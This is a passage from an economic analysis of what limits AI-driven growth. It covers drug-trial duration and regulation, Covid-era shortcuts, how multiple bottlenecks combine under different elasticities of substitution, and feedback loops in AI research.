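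Osteoporosis also shows that a high success rate can coexist with very few new drugs. A rat model predicts the response to treatment so well that 83.7% of phase III trials succeed, far above the average, yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Teslo attributes this to the cost of a phase III trial, which is $500 million to $1 billion, mainly because the trial has to wait for patients to have fractures. Cheap older medicines probably put investors off too, so this case can't show how much of the shortage is due to trial costs.

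### Amodei's forecast

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. In a later interview, which Teslo quotes, he suggested that better drugs would make trials much faster and that trials might take one year.

This argument is right that a drug with a large effect needs few patients to prove it. With a difference as large as zasocitinib's, about 70% against 12%, a trial with roughly a dozen patients in each group would usually detect the benefit. But doctors also need to know about harm. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one person in a thousand, a trial has to treat about 3,000 people. A better molecule might have fewer such side effects, but someone would still have to check, either before approval or afterwards.

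A tenfold rise in the number of new drugs would mean about 780 a year instead of 78. Even if no drug failed, that would take more than three times as many trial participants as in the earlier example, or trials less than a third as large. Timing is also a problem, because at the 2025 median, a drug that entered phase I at the start of Amodei's decade would reach patients at the end of it. The IQVIA Institute expects an average of 70 to 80 launches a year over the next five years, but it assumes that success rates don't change.

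Biological knowledge could advance much faster than the supply of approved medicines. Scientists might work out the causes of many diseases within the decade Amodei describes, and treatments could follow in the next. That would still be an extraordinary change, and it fits the record better than cures arriving within the first decade.

The disease determines how close trials could come to one year. Psoriasis patients show a clear response within 16 weeks, yet the FDA's decision on zasocitinib will come about seven years after the drug was identified. Waiting for skin to clear takes up little of that time, so better planning, faster recruitment and shorter gaps could save years. Even if an osteoporosis trial recruited every patient on the first day, researchers would still have to wait three to five years for fractures, unless regulators accepted an earlier measure. Treatments for ageing would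 take the longest to test, because showing that people live longer could mean following them for decades.

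## Delays set by rules rather than by nature

Researchers running an osteoporosis trial must wait for patients to have fractures, and the length of that wait depends on biology. But people decide how much evidence a company needs before the trial can start, who must approve it, and whether an earlier measurement could be used instead of fractures. Governments could change those decisions without waiting for new science.

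### Permission for a first trial

Before testing a new drug in people in the US, a company sends the FDA an investigational new drug application (IND). It covers the animal tests, how the company makes the drug and the plan for the trial, and it can run to a few thousand pages. The trial may go ahead after 30 days unless the FDA objects.

In Australia, a company planning a trial only notifies the regulator, which does not evaluate any data at that point, according to the TGA's *Clinical Trial Notification (CTN) scheme*. The trial must be approved by an ethics committee and the hospital. China's regulator has 60 working days to object to a trial. In 2025 it added a shorter route for selected drugs, according to CCFDIE's *Policy Interpretation of the Announcement on Optimizing of the Review and Approval* (2025). Companies that use this route must promise to enroll their first Chinese participant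 within 12 weeks. The UK regulator, the MHRA (2026), aims to assess new trials within 30 days.

| Country | Regulator's review | Faster route added in 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US | 30 days | Pilot in which the FDA reads each part of the application as the company finishes it |
| China | Up to 60 working days, about 50 on average | 30 working days |
| Australia | None at notification | – |
| UK | 29 days (median, September 2026) | 14 days for some low-risk trials, planned by the end of 2026 |

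Even China's fast route takes thirty working days, or six weeks, which is longer than the FDA's standard review. Yet FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) warns that phase I trials that take up to two years in the US take nine months in China. That compares a slow US trial with what may be a typical Chinese one, but any real gap must come mostly from steps outside the formal review.

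### Caution before and after the review

US companies take an average of 380 days from asking the FDA for a preliminary meeting to submitting the application, according to the US health department's reform plan, *Operation TrialBlazer* (HHS, 2026). After the FDA's 30-day review, ethics approval and hospital contracts can add up to 13 months.

IFP's *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026) estimates that going from a chosen drug candidate to the first dose takes about 26.5 months in the US and 19 in Australia. IFP, a think tank that favours faster trials, based these figures largely on industry interviews. Most of the difference comes from manufacturing work. Many US companies formally validate every laboratory test before applying, although the FDA does not require it, and a single test of a new drug's potency can take six months to a year. Some also collect more than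 six months of data on how well the drug keeps, but the FDA asks only for enough to cover the trial.

Companies do this because submitting too little could lead the FDA to halt the trial. An Australian company can meet its ethics committee as often as weekly and ask how much it needs to submit. Australian hospitals also use a common contract, whereas each US hospital negotiates its own.

If the 10-year median for clinical development starts with the first dose, the whole US path takes about 12 years, and the 7.5 months that Australia saves are about 5% of it. The saving matters more to a small company. IFP describes a typical one as spending $2 million a month with enough cash for two years, so a 7.5-month delay would use up nearly a third of its money before it had any results in people.

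Waiting for permission can also delay a trial that has already started. US researchers wait an average of 260 days between deciding to change a trial's plan and getting the last approval. In a UK pilot, the regulator handled changes that raised no new safety concerns in an average of seven days, according to the MHRA's *Launch of clinical trial reforms* (2026). The US average includes riskier changes, so the gap between comparable changes is smaller. But a team that learns something from each group of patients has to wait for approval each time it wants to change the plan in response.

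### The reforms so far

The average time to set up a commercial trial in the UK fell from 169 days to 122 in a year, according to the UK government's *Government drives forward its 150 day clinical trial target* (2026). New trial regulations came into force only afterwards, on 28 April 2026, so the improvement came from better administration under the old rules. In *Patients to benefit sooner as UK boosts clinical trials attractiveness* (2026), the MHRA expected about one in five studies to move to a notification route under the new regulations. Trials can still be slow to start after approval. Clinical Trials Arena reports that only 56% of UK studies opened to recruitment within 60 days of approval in January 2026, against a target of 90%.

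The FDA (2026) opened its pilot in September. Approved research institutions will help companies prepare their applications, and the FDA will review each part as it arrives. Submissions start in 2027, according to BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026). Because the FDA will still review every application, IFP warns that the institutions could become an extra layer of checks. The FDA has also published clearer advice on manufacturing data, which it says can save companies 6 to 12 months. If companies trust the advice enough to submit less data, that saving would nearly match the time advantage IFP attributes to Australia.

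Another change could reduce the number of large phase III trials. The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful ones, but new draft guidance, listed among its 2026 reforms, explains when one trial plus other confirming evidence may be enough. In the earlier example with 435,000 trial participants, halving the number of participants needed in phase III would raise yearly approvals from 78 to about 106. But if the two trials would have run at the same time, dropping one wouldn't get a drug to patients any sooner. It would also remove a safeguard against chance results. At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two, so the risk of relying on one trial depends heavily on how strong the confirming evidence has to be.

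### What governments and companies shortened during Covid-19

Moderna gave its Covid-19 vaccine to the first volunteer in March 2020, about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial in late July and had final results in under four months. The FDA authorised their vaccine on 11 December. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

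The companies saved time by overlapping steps they normally take one after another. They prepared the later phases while the early ones were still running, manufactured doses during the trials, and sent data to regulators as it came in. Years of research on related viruses and on mRNA vaccines also gave them a head start. Their trials were still large. Pfizer's had more than 43,000 participants, who received two doses three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted a median of two months' follow-up after the second dose.

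The trials could finish quickly because so many people were catching the virus. Pfizer planned its final analysis for when 164 participants had fallen ill, and the analysis included 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group. If infections had been a tenth as common, Pfizer would have needed roughly ten times as many participants, or years instead of months, to collect as many cases.

Governments took on much of the financial risk. The US gave Moderna about $955 million for development and ordered 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion before the main trial had results. At the success rate used earlier, companies that prepared every drug for sale during phase III would waste the preparation money on 42% of them. The rush also meant losing some information, because the companies offered the vaccines to the placebo groups after authorisation, which ended the long-term comparison.

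Britain's RECOVERY trial tested existing drugs on people in hospital with Covid-19. It enrolled its first patient nine days after researchers drafted the plan. Hospital staff entered a few details online, a computer assigned treatments at random, and researchers took many outcomes from health records. Within 100 days, they knew that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced the death rate among patients on ventilators from 41% to 29%. The trial still compared about 6,400 randomly assigned patients and followed them for 28 days.

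Short forms and quick approvals could work for other diseases too, but RECOVERY also had other advantages. Doctors already knew its drugs' side effects, patients' outcomes were clear within a month, and the wards were full of eligible patients. Hospitals also prioritized Covid-19 research and paused many other trials, which they cannot do for every trial.

### What the rules protect

In 2006, six healthy men in London received an antibody called TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of a dose that had seemed safe in monkeys. All six suffered organ failure but survived. Researchers had dosed them minutes apart, too quickly to see the first man's reaction before treating the last. Regulators now expect researchers to treat one person first and wait, which usually delays a trial by days rather than months.

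Large trials catch harms that early measurements miss. Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol by 72% and lowered "bad" cholesterol by 25%. In a phase III trial of about 15,000 people, 93 of those who took it died, compared with 59 in the control group. If regulators had accepted cholesterol as proof of benefit and a million similar patients had taken the drug for as long, about 4,500 more of them would have died at the trial's death rates.

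The rules also make companies pay for knowledge that everyone can use. If a company could sell a drug without a trial, it would have little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one that might show the drug didn't work. Early in the pandemic, doctors gave many patients the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine and learned little from it, because they had no proper comparison group. The RECOVERY trial found that 27% of patients who received it died, compared with 25% of those who didn't. Public money paid for that research and for the trial's test of dexamethasone, whose patent had expired long before.

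IFP reports that Australia has run more than 18,000 trials since 2006 with no evidence of worse safety than in the US. Serious harm is rare in early trials, so a small difference could go unnoticed, but Australia's record is fair evidence that regulators can reduce the paperwork for phase I. It is not evidence that they could skip trials like torcetrapib's.

### How much of the delay the rules cause

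Rules will cap AI-driven growth only if they cause the delay, governments keep them even as the losses from delay grow, and no other country offers a faster route.

Estimates of what the delay costs often don't separate the rules from the trials they require. Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long* describes a report by Unleash Prosperity, a free-market policy group, that values a one-year cut in the FDA's process at more than $10 trillion. The FDA's final review takes about ten months, so a one-year cut would have to come mainly from the trials that show whether drugs work. Reforms could cut some of that time, but doctors and insurers would want much of the same evidence even if the law didn't require it.

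The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2025) estimated that if drug review alone took nine months longer, the US would eventually get 2% fewer new drugs, or about one fewer a year. A nearly instant review would bring each drug to patients sooner and, if the effect is similar in the other direction, add about one drug a year.

### Whether the rules change as delay grows costlier

The economist Tyler Cowen (2025) argues in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* that if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the rate of approval would become the limit "until the FDA gets its act together". He applies the same reasoning to offices, universities and government bodies, where people adopt new tools slowly. He also cites Baumol's argument about slow sectors, and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that additional intelligence is worth less as other constraints tighten.

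Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth. He repeated roughly that figure in a 2026 talk, according to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). An economy that grew 2.5% a year instead of 2% would be 28% larger after 50 years.

The drug example works better for trials than for approval. The FDA has no quota, and drug companies pay fees that help fund its reviewers, so more applications would bring in more money to hire them. Training reviewers takes time, but AI could help them read applications. The MHRA reports that a significant increase in applications to sell or change medicines has only slightly lengthened some of its reviews. Finding ten times as many trial patients would be much harder than expanding review.

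Cowen's reasoning also implies that reform becomes more valuable as AI improves. If ten times as many good drugs are waiting, each month of delay does patients roughly ten times as much harm. Governments have responded to such pressure before. FDA reviews became much faster after a 1992 law introduced the company fees, and regulators moved quickly during the pandemic. The current US reforms have support from both parties, though BioCentury attributes them to competition from other countries, not to AI.

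Officials still have reasons to move slowly. The public can identify people harmed by a bad drug more easily than those who died waiting for a good one. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* cites research showing that market leaders are more likely than other firms to have political connections and less likely to innovate, so some may defend rules that keep rivals out. It also cites a finding that federal regulation alone cannot explain why the US economy has become less dynamic. According to IFP, the FDA could not fully copy Australia's approach unless Congress let it rely on outside reviewers' decisions and exempted early trials from commercial manufacturing standards.

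The record therefore suggests that these rules are more likely to change slowly and partially than to stay fixed. Partial reform can still leave a large delay if AI improves much faster than governments act.

### Whether another country offers a faster route

Other countries already host many first trials. Since 2020, yearly US trial applications have fallen from 2,182 to 1,960, while phase I trials in China have risen from 601 to 1,168, according to LifeSciVC's *Make US INDs Great Again* (2026). North American companies sponsor 42% of Australia's phase I cancer trials.

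Later trials are harder to move abroad because they need many more patients. Companies also want to sell in the US, so wherever they test, they have to produce evidence the FDA will accept. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026), US officials have discussed higher fees for applications without domestic trial data, which would make testing abroad less attractive.

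In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu responded to a broader version of the argument, that rules on AI itself could prevent explosive growth. They argue that this would require governments to coordinate, and they expect such coordination to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. *Explosive Growth from AI*, Epoch AI's summary of their review, adds that cheaper training will let more countries and companies build advanced AI, but still counts regulation among the strongest objections to explosive growth.

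Suppose a country with 5% of world output lets AI take over all work and grows by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 2%. After about 12 years, that country would produce half of the world's output. Other countries would have to prevent this or accept being left behind, and many would probably relax their own rules before that happened.

Medicine fits this reasoning less well. A country that approves drugs faster gains better health and some investment, but nothing close to 30% growth. Unlike AI training, trials are not getting cheaper. Regulators also coordinate through an international council whose guidelines China has adopted in full. These shared standards make it less likely that a major country will approve drugs on much weaker evidence, though they have not stopped Australia from starting trials sooner.

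Foreign competition helps least with things that people cannot import. *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* summarises the view that AI will not transform housing, mainly because of land-use rules. A US company can run its first drug trial in Melbourne and bring the results home, but faster planning permission there does not help anyone build a house in California.

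## When limits add up, when they multiply, and when only the tightest counts

An economy with abundant AI could still have slow drug trials, too few electrical transformers and strict planning rules at once. How much these limits reduce growth together depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution (σ).

Suppose AI makes every task in the economy 100 times as productive, except for one or two stuck tasks that don't improve. Each stuck task initially accounts for 10% of all costs, and workers and machines don't move between tasks. If nothing were stuck, output would rise 100-fold. The table shows how much output rises under the CES formula with one or two tasks stuck, and the penalty, or the factor by which the stuck tasks cut the gain.

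| σ | Gain, one task stuck | Gain, two tasks stuck | Penalty, one stuck | Penalty, two stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 times | 40 times | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 39 times | 19 times | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 times | 4.8 times | 10.9 | 20.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 2.0 times | 37 | 50 |
| 0 | None | None | 100 | 100 |

At σ = 1, penalties multiply. Each stuck task divides the gain by about 1.6, so two divide it by about 2.5. At σ = 0.5, penalties add. The divisor starts at 1 and each stuck task adds 9.9, so one stuck task divides the gain by 10.9 and two divide it by 20.8. At σ = 0, output equals the smallest input, so one stuck task removes the whole gain and a second makes no difference.

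One formula covers all these cases. Say that a task lags by a factor of 100 if it is a hundredth as productive as it would have been had it kept up, and by a factor of 1 if it has kept up. Then

penalty^k = sum over all tasks of (cost share × lag^k), where k = (1 − σ)/σ

At σ = 0.5, k is 1, and the penalty is the ordinary average of the lags, weighted by cost share. With one stuck task, the penalty is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9. As σ rises towards 1, the average becomes a geometric mean, so the effects multiply. As σ falls towards 0, the largest lag outweighs all the others.

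Stronger complementarity therefore makes one bottleneck much worse, while further bottlenecks matter less by comparison. At σ = 1, each of two stuck tasks divides the gain by 1.6. At σ = 0.3, the first divides it by 37 and the second divides what is left by only 1.3. The second task's effect first grows as σ falls, dividing the gain by about 2 at σ = 0.75, and then shrinks towards nothing. An economist who believes σ is very low needs to find the tightest limit and can largely ignore the rest, while one who believes it is close to 1 needs to include every limit in the forecast.

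If slow trials alone would take away 40% of the gain from AI and scarce electricity alone would take away 30%, then by the same formula the two together leave 42% of the gain at σ = 1, 48% at σ = 0.5, and 60% as σ approaches 0. Adding the losses would leave 30%, which is correct only if the inputs are perfect substitutes, so that each contributes to output on its own. Otherwise, adding up the percentage losses from a list of bottlenecks exaggerates their combined effect.

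### Removing the last bottleneck

The pattern reverses when stuck tasks are freed, and the last one freed raises output the most. With two stuck tasks and σ at 0.5, output is 4.8 times its old level. Freeing one task raises output to 9.2 times the old level, a 1.9-fold increase. Freeing the other as well raises it to 100 times, a further 10.9-fold increase. At σ = 0, freeing only one of the two tasks doesn't raise output at all.

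This makes it easy to misjudge a reform. If a government speeds up grid connections while transformers remain scarce, few new data centres will open, and officials may conclude that connections were never the problem. The same reform could have a large effect a few years later, once factories have made enough transformers.

Spreading effort across bottlenecks can also increase the total gain. Suppose researchers could either make one of the two stuck tasks 100 times as productive or make both ten times as productive. At σ = 0.5, improving one task gives a total gain of 9.2 times, while improving both gives 36 times. At σ = 1, both plans give 63 times.

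### Stages that take time and stages that can fail

Suppose a project has ten stages that each take a year and must be done one after another. If AI makes nine of them 100 times as fast and leaves the other unchanged, the project takes 1.09 years instead of ten, which is 9.2 times as fast. If two stages stay slow, it takes 2.08 years and is 4.8 times as fast. These results match those in the table for σ = 0.5 because the stage times add up, as in Amdahl's law.

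Speeding up either slow stage saves 0.99 years, but whichever is sped up last raises the rate of progress far more. A patient waiting for one particular drug cares about the years saved. The rate matters more for a technology that advances through many such projects in a row, because a team that finishes each project in a tenth of a year instead of a full year can complete ten times as many.

If the two slow stages can run side by side, the project takes 1.08 years. The extra slow stage adds almost no time because only the longest wait counts. Covid-19 vaccine makers saved much of their time this way.

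When a product works only if every step goes right, the chances of success at each step multiply. If there are ten steps and each goes right 63% of the time, about one attempt in 100 succeeds. If AI made every step certain, the success rate would rise a hundredfold. It would rise 63-fold if one step stayed at 63%, and 40-fold if two did. These are the results for σ = 1. A drug candidate's chances of passing each trial phase multiply in the same way, so three modest improvements in success rates could double the number of approvals.

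Many real projects combine these patterns. If a stage has to start again whenever it fails, a one-year stage that works half the time takes two years on average. Doubling either its speed or its success rate would save one year. The expected times of the stages still add, so a slow, unreliable stage can account for most of a project's time when every other stage is nearly instant.

### When workers can move

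The calculations so far assume that workers stay in the same task. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, work out what happens when some or all workers can switch between industries. If nobody can switch, their model gives the formula behind the table. If everyone can, workers move from the tasks that have improved to those that haven't.

In the worked example at σ = 0.5, this raises the gain from 9.2 times to 28 times with one stuck task, and from 4.8 to 13 times with two. With one stuck task, the share of workers doing it rises from 10% to 53%. The true gain should lie between the two extremes and rise over time as people retrain and firms reorganise.

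Moving workers makes an even greater difference at σ = 0. One stuck task wipes out the gain if workers cannot move, but if they can, output rises 9.2-fold with one stuck task and 4.8-fold with two, the same as in the project whose stages follow one another. The second stuck task nearly halves output because both need the same workers. So the rule that only the tightest limit counts holds only if inputs can neither replace each other nor share resources. Data centres come close to this in the short run, because chips sit idle without electricity and the engineers who make memory chips cannot quickly start making gas turbines. Over a decade, investors can move money between the two industries, so easing one shortage leaves less money for easing the other.

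It also matters whether the parts of the economy that cannot use AI are whole industries or single firms. Baqaee and Farhi note that different industries tend to be complements, while firms in the same industry tend to be substitutes. If one drug company cannot use AI, its rivals can expand, but software companies cannot take the place of the whole drug industry.

### Why an input's size is a poor guide

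For small changes, the distinction between adding and multiplying hardly matters. If two tasks each account for 10% of costs and each lag by 1%, they lower output by about 0.1% each and 0.2% together, whether σ is 1 or 0.5. Economists often rely on a general version of this result, Hulten's theorem, which states that a small productivity change in one industry affects total output in proportion to the industry's sales as a share of GDP.

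Hulten's theorem does not hold for large changes. A collapse of electricity generation would do more damage than a collapse of Walmart, because most factories have little to use in place of electricity, while shoppers can go to other shops. The theorem implies equal damage, since each has sales of about 4% of US GDP. Baqaee and Farhi show that the difference depends on how easily other inputs can replace the lost one and how freely workers can move between industries. They also prove that when two industries change at once, the total effect is generally not the sum of the separate effects.

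The oil crises of the 1970s show how large the error can be. World oil production fell about 13% short of its trend between 1973 and 1980. Crude oil was worth 1.8% of world GDP in 1972. With that share, Hulten's theorem implies that the shortfall reduced world output by 0.23%. But as oil became scarce, its price rose so much that its share of GDP reached 7.6% by 1979. Using the average of the two shares, 4.7%, gives a loss of 0.61%, nearly three times as much. The size of the shortfall is open to dispute, but the ratio between the two estimates does not depend on it.

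The mistake would be larger for AI, because AI could open much wider gaps between inputs. In the worked example at σ = 0.5, the stuck task accounts for 10% of costs before AI arrives and 92% afterwards.

Complementarity also makes a fall in an input's productivity matter more than an equally large rise. If σ is 0.5 and an input accounts for 10% of costs, making that input ten times as productive raises output by 10%, while making it a tenth as productive lowers output by 47%. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that because of this asymmetry, ordinary ups and downs in individual industries lower average US output by 0.2% to 1.3%. An unreliable supply of power or parts can therefore lower output even if the average supply is adequate.

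### Slow tasks within fields, slow fields within the economy

Bottlenecks can slow an economy twice, because research feeds into production. Slow tasks limit progress in each field of research, and the fields that progress slowly then limit the whole economy. Benjamin Jones calls this the double bottleneck, or "double averaging down".

Suppose AI makes nine tenths of the research tasks in one field 100 times as productive. If σ is 0.5 and nobody changes tasks, research in that field goes about nine times as fast. Productivity in the half of the economy that uses this research then grows by 10% a year, up from 1.1%. In the other half, where experiments are slow, it still grows by 1%. If σ between the two halves is also 0.5, total growth starts at 5.5% a year, about five times its previous rate. As goods from the fast half become cheaper, that half's share of spending falls from 50% to 15%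 over 20 years, and total growth falls to about 2.4%, a little more than double its previous rate.

Two changes to the example make the outlook more hopeful. If workers can move freely into the slow half, growth after 20 years is about 3.7%. If the slow part starts with only a tenth of the economy, growth stays rapid for decades. It starts at 9.1% and is still 6.6% after 20 years, though it falls to about 2% after 50. Both versions assume that the fast part keeps growing by 10% a year even as ideas get harder to find.

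Jones concludes that growth ten times as fast as today's would require overcoming bottlenecks in a large share of research fields. He makes a similar point about health. The failure of any one of several organs can kill a person, so curing one disease leaves people exposed to the others. Living much longer would take progress against cancer, heart disease, dementia and many other conditions at once.

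Baqaee and Farhi measure how much this kind of averaging has slowed the US economy. They add up each industry's productivity growth from 1948 to 2014, weighted by its share of the economy. TFP grew by 68% using the actual shares each year, but would have grown by 87% if every industry had kept its 1948 share. The shift towards industries with slow productivity growth therefore took away just over a fifth of the growth.

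Not all of this is due to complementarity. The calculation also includes the effect of people spending more on services such as health care as they get richer. Even so, it shows that averaging down is real and was moderate in the past. It might be stronger with AI, because the gap in the example above, between 10% and 1% a year, is much wider than most of the gaps between industries in the twentieth century.

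### Whether uneven progress has slowed innovation

In the double bottleneck, slow fields reduce the benefit of fast ones, but the fast ones keep advancing. Acemoglu and colleagues propose that uneven progress among an industry's suppliers also slows innovation in the industry itself, much as poor batteries once held back cars.

To test this, they studied 462 US manufacturing industries over five-year periods from 1977 to 2007. For each industry, they calculated the average and variance of its suppliers' TFP growth, giving more weight to suppliers the industry spent more on. The variance measures how widely the suppliers differed. If the theory is right, an industry whose two suppliers improve by 0% and 10% should improve less than one whose suppliers both improve by 5%, even though the average is the same.

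Doubling the variance in suppliers' progress was associated with TFP growth about 0.9 percentage points lower over five years. Acemoglu and colleagues also held average progress constant and looked separately at the best and worst suppliers. Faster progress among the worst was associated with faster growth for the customer, while faster progress among the best was associated with slower growth. This would be expected if the worst suppliers were limiting the customer's growth.

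The variance of TFP growth across manufacturing is roughly three times what it was before the mid-1970s, and computers and electronics account for much of the rise. The estimates imply that if the variance among suppliers had stayed at its 1977 to 1987 level, manufacturing TFP would have grown by 6.5% in an average five-year period between 1997 and 2007, instead of 3.3%. If the ten fastest industries had grown more slowly and the slower half faster, enough to cut the variance by 23% without changing average growth, manufacturing TFP growth would have been 0.6 points higher.

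An industry and its suppliers might slow down together for some unrelated reason. To check for this, Acemoglu and colleagues used industry trends in France, Germany and Britain to isolate changes in technology that were not specific to the US, and got similar results. They also found that uneven progress among suppliers in later years did not predict slower growth earlier, as it might if both reflected a long-running trend. The pattern was less precise but still present when they excluded computers and electronics. Similarly, inventors in a field patented less when the fields they drew on had advanced unevenly.

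The most serious objection, made by Fernald and Piga (2023) in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, is that the main data set shows a different history of productivity from other sources and misses the well-known speed-up of the mid-1990s. When they repeated the analysis with better data that divide the economy into fewer, broader industries, uneven progress among suppliers was, if anything, good for growth. They call the theory an intriguing conjecture that falls "short of proven fact".

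Broader industry categories could hide the effect, since one that combines batteries with other electrical goods averages away much of the unevenness, though averaging would explain a weak result better than a reversed one. The detailed study therefore suggests that uneven progress slows innovation, but the jump from 3.3% to 6.5% is too uncertain to use in a forecast about AI. The double bottleneck does not depend on that jump, because slow industries become a larger share of the economy even if they have no effect on innovation elsewhere.

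If the theory is right, AI could reduce or worsen the imbalance. Software and electronics were already ahead, so further progress there would widen the gap. Acemoglu and colleagues list pharmaceutical preparation, basic inorganic chemicals and electronic connectors among the leading bottlenecks, and AI that helped these industries would narrow the gap. They predict that total productivity should rise rapidly if lagging industries catch up, though they call this prediction "perhaps even rash", according to Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns*. The prediction matches the worked example, in which freeing the last stuck task brings most of the gain.

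### Effects that spread through supply chains

A shortage in one industry can also worsen itself by raising costs for that industry's suppliers. Charles Jones (2011), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, gives the example of electricity. Expensive power raises costs in banking and construction, which makes it harder to finance and build dams. Power then becomes even more expensive.

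About half the value of what firms produce comes from goods and services they buy from other firms. If every firm becomes 1% more productive, its customers get cheaper inputs, which adds another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. Supply chains therefore double the effect. Extra output also pays for more machines, and with capital earning a third of income, this multiplies the effect by another 1.5. Together the two multipliers equal 3, so in Jones's simple model doubling productivity raises output eightfold, compared with 2.8-fold without the supply chains.

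The multiplier magnifies the harm from theft, bad roads or power cuts, and it would also magnify the gains from AI wherever AI improves things that other firms buy. Jones found the effects of complementarity harder to measure. They were often smaller than one might expect, because firms can usually find some way to substitute.

Few industries are completely stuck, because they also buy inputs from other industries. A hospital may find no way to speed up nursing, but it also buys scanners, software, medicines and electricity. Suppose half the cost of the stuck task in the worked example goes on inputs that AI has made 100 times as abundant. If these combine with the unimproved half at σ = 0.5, the stuck task becomes about twice as productive, and the gain for the whole economy rises from 9.2 times to 17 times. If they combine at σ = 1, the stuck task becomes ten times as productive, and the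 gain is 53 times.

Other limits can ease each other in the same way. More efficient chips need less power for the same work, cheap power makes poorer copper ores worth refining, and robots could help build the factories that make both chips and robots. A good simulation can reduce the need for both laboratories and patients. In each case, treating the limits as independent overstates their combined penalty.

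Limits can also tighten each other. If data centres and factories both expand, they compete for the same transformers, just as automated researchers and their experiments compete for chips. A single shortage can be counted as several limits. Slow planning offices, for example, might delay power lines, chip factories and laboratories, but hiring more planners could speed up all three. Multiplying three separate penalties would then give the right total slowdown, but treating them as three separate problems would overstate the work needed to fix it.

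### Feedback loops

Bottlenecks combine differently when output feeds back into its own production. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and more research produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link as the percentage rise in one quantity when the one before it rises by 1%. Multiplying these percentages gives the strength of the loop. Progress keeps speeding up with the same people and chips if the strength is above 1, but slows down unless someone adds more of them if it is below 1.

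Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 1% more capable, a 1% gain in capability raises research effort by 0.8%, and a 1% rise in research effort eventually improves algorithms by 1.5%, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The strength of this feedback loop is 1 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, and progress accelerates because that is above 1. If scarce chips, poor data and slow experiments each weaken one link by 10%, the strength falls to 1.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.87, and progress slows down even though each bottleneck looks minor on its own.

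Three bottlenecks that each weaken a loop by 10% can stop it from accelerating only if its strength is slightly above 1. A loop of strength 3 would still have a strength of about 2.2, and a loop of strength 0.5 would not accelerate even without the bottlenecks. In one estimate, each point of AI capability made research 9% more productive, but self-sustaining acceleration required 15%, so the actual loop's strength was about 0.6. Errors in estimating the links also multiply, so modest errors in each could put the true strength on either side of 1.

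The strengths of separate loops add together. More capable AI also brings in revenue, which buys more chips for training. Suppose revenue rises by 0.4% when capability rises by 1%, the number of chips keeps pace with revenue, and 1% more chips makes AI 0.5% more capable. This loop has a strength of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Adding it to the weakened research loop gives a total of 1.07, which is enough for acceleration. So a limit that stops one loop doesn't necessarily stop progress if another loop avoids that limit.

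The strength of a loop can also change as AI improves. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, training a model requires two processes whose computing costs add, and AI helps to improve only one of them. If the processes cost the same at first, making the improving one 1% more efficient raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once it is nine times as efficient, a further 1% adds only 0.1%, because the other process now accounts for 90% of the cost. A loop that starts with a strength of 1.5 drops to 1 by the time the improving process is twice as efficient, when total computing cost has fallen by only a quarter.

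Growth therefore speeds up, then stalls until AI starts to improve the other process as well. Even correct evidence of acceleration over a few months can thus be a poor guide to the following years. The acceleration may come from rapid progress on the easiest part of the work, such as making code run faster, while harder parts, such as designing new kinds of model, continue at their old pace.

An acceleration in AI research might also stay confined to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad skills that raise economic output. AI might become extremely good at optimising code, which is easy to check, without becoming much better at running a factory or caring for patients. The research loop could then have a strength above 1 while the rest of the economy barely speeds up. If the broad skills improve, the economic loop becomes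 stronger, but it works more slowly than the research loop because revenue has to be invested in chip factories, power stations and data centres, which must be built before they can make AI more capable.

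## Whether limits hold growth down or only delay it

A slow task only delays growth if machines eventually take it over, but it can hold growth down permanently if they never do. Jones and Tonetti simulate both outcomes with a model of the US economy, and the growth figures look the same in both for most of a century.

### Three possible endings

In the model, every task is essential, and firms give a task to machines once machines can do it more cheaply than people. This process could end in three ways:

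- People keep some tasks forever. Growth speeds up while machines take over everything else, then slows. Eventually output per person grows only as fast as people get better at the tasks they still do, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.
- Machines take over every task by some date. Output then depends only on how many machines there are and how good they are. Machines can make more machines, so growth explodes.
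- The share of tasks that people do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Growth can explode or settle at a steady rate, depending on how strongly new technology helps to produce more of it.

Jones and Tonetti think people are likely to keep doing some tasks themselves for at least several decades. Their examples include looking after a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

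In the simulation based on past patterns, the three growth paths are indistinguishable for 75 years because they differ only in what happens to the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19% of tasks in US private business in 2023. If machines took over 2% of the remaining tasks each year, people's share would take about 90 years to fall to 3%. At 4% a year, it would take about 45 years. Whether machines could do the last 3% would not matter until then.

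Growth statistics from the next few decades therefore can't show whether a bottleneck is permanent. Evidence about particular tasks, such as whether robots can nurse patients, would be more useful.

### How much past growth came from automation

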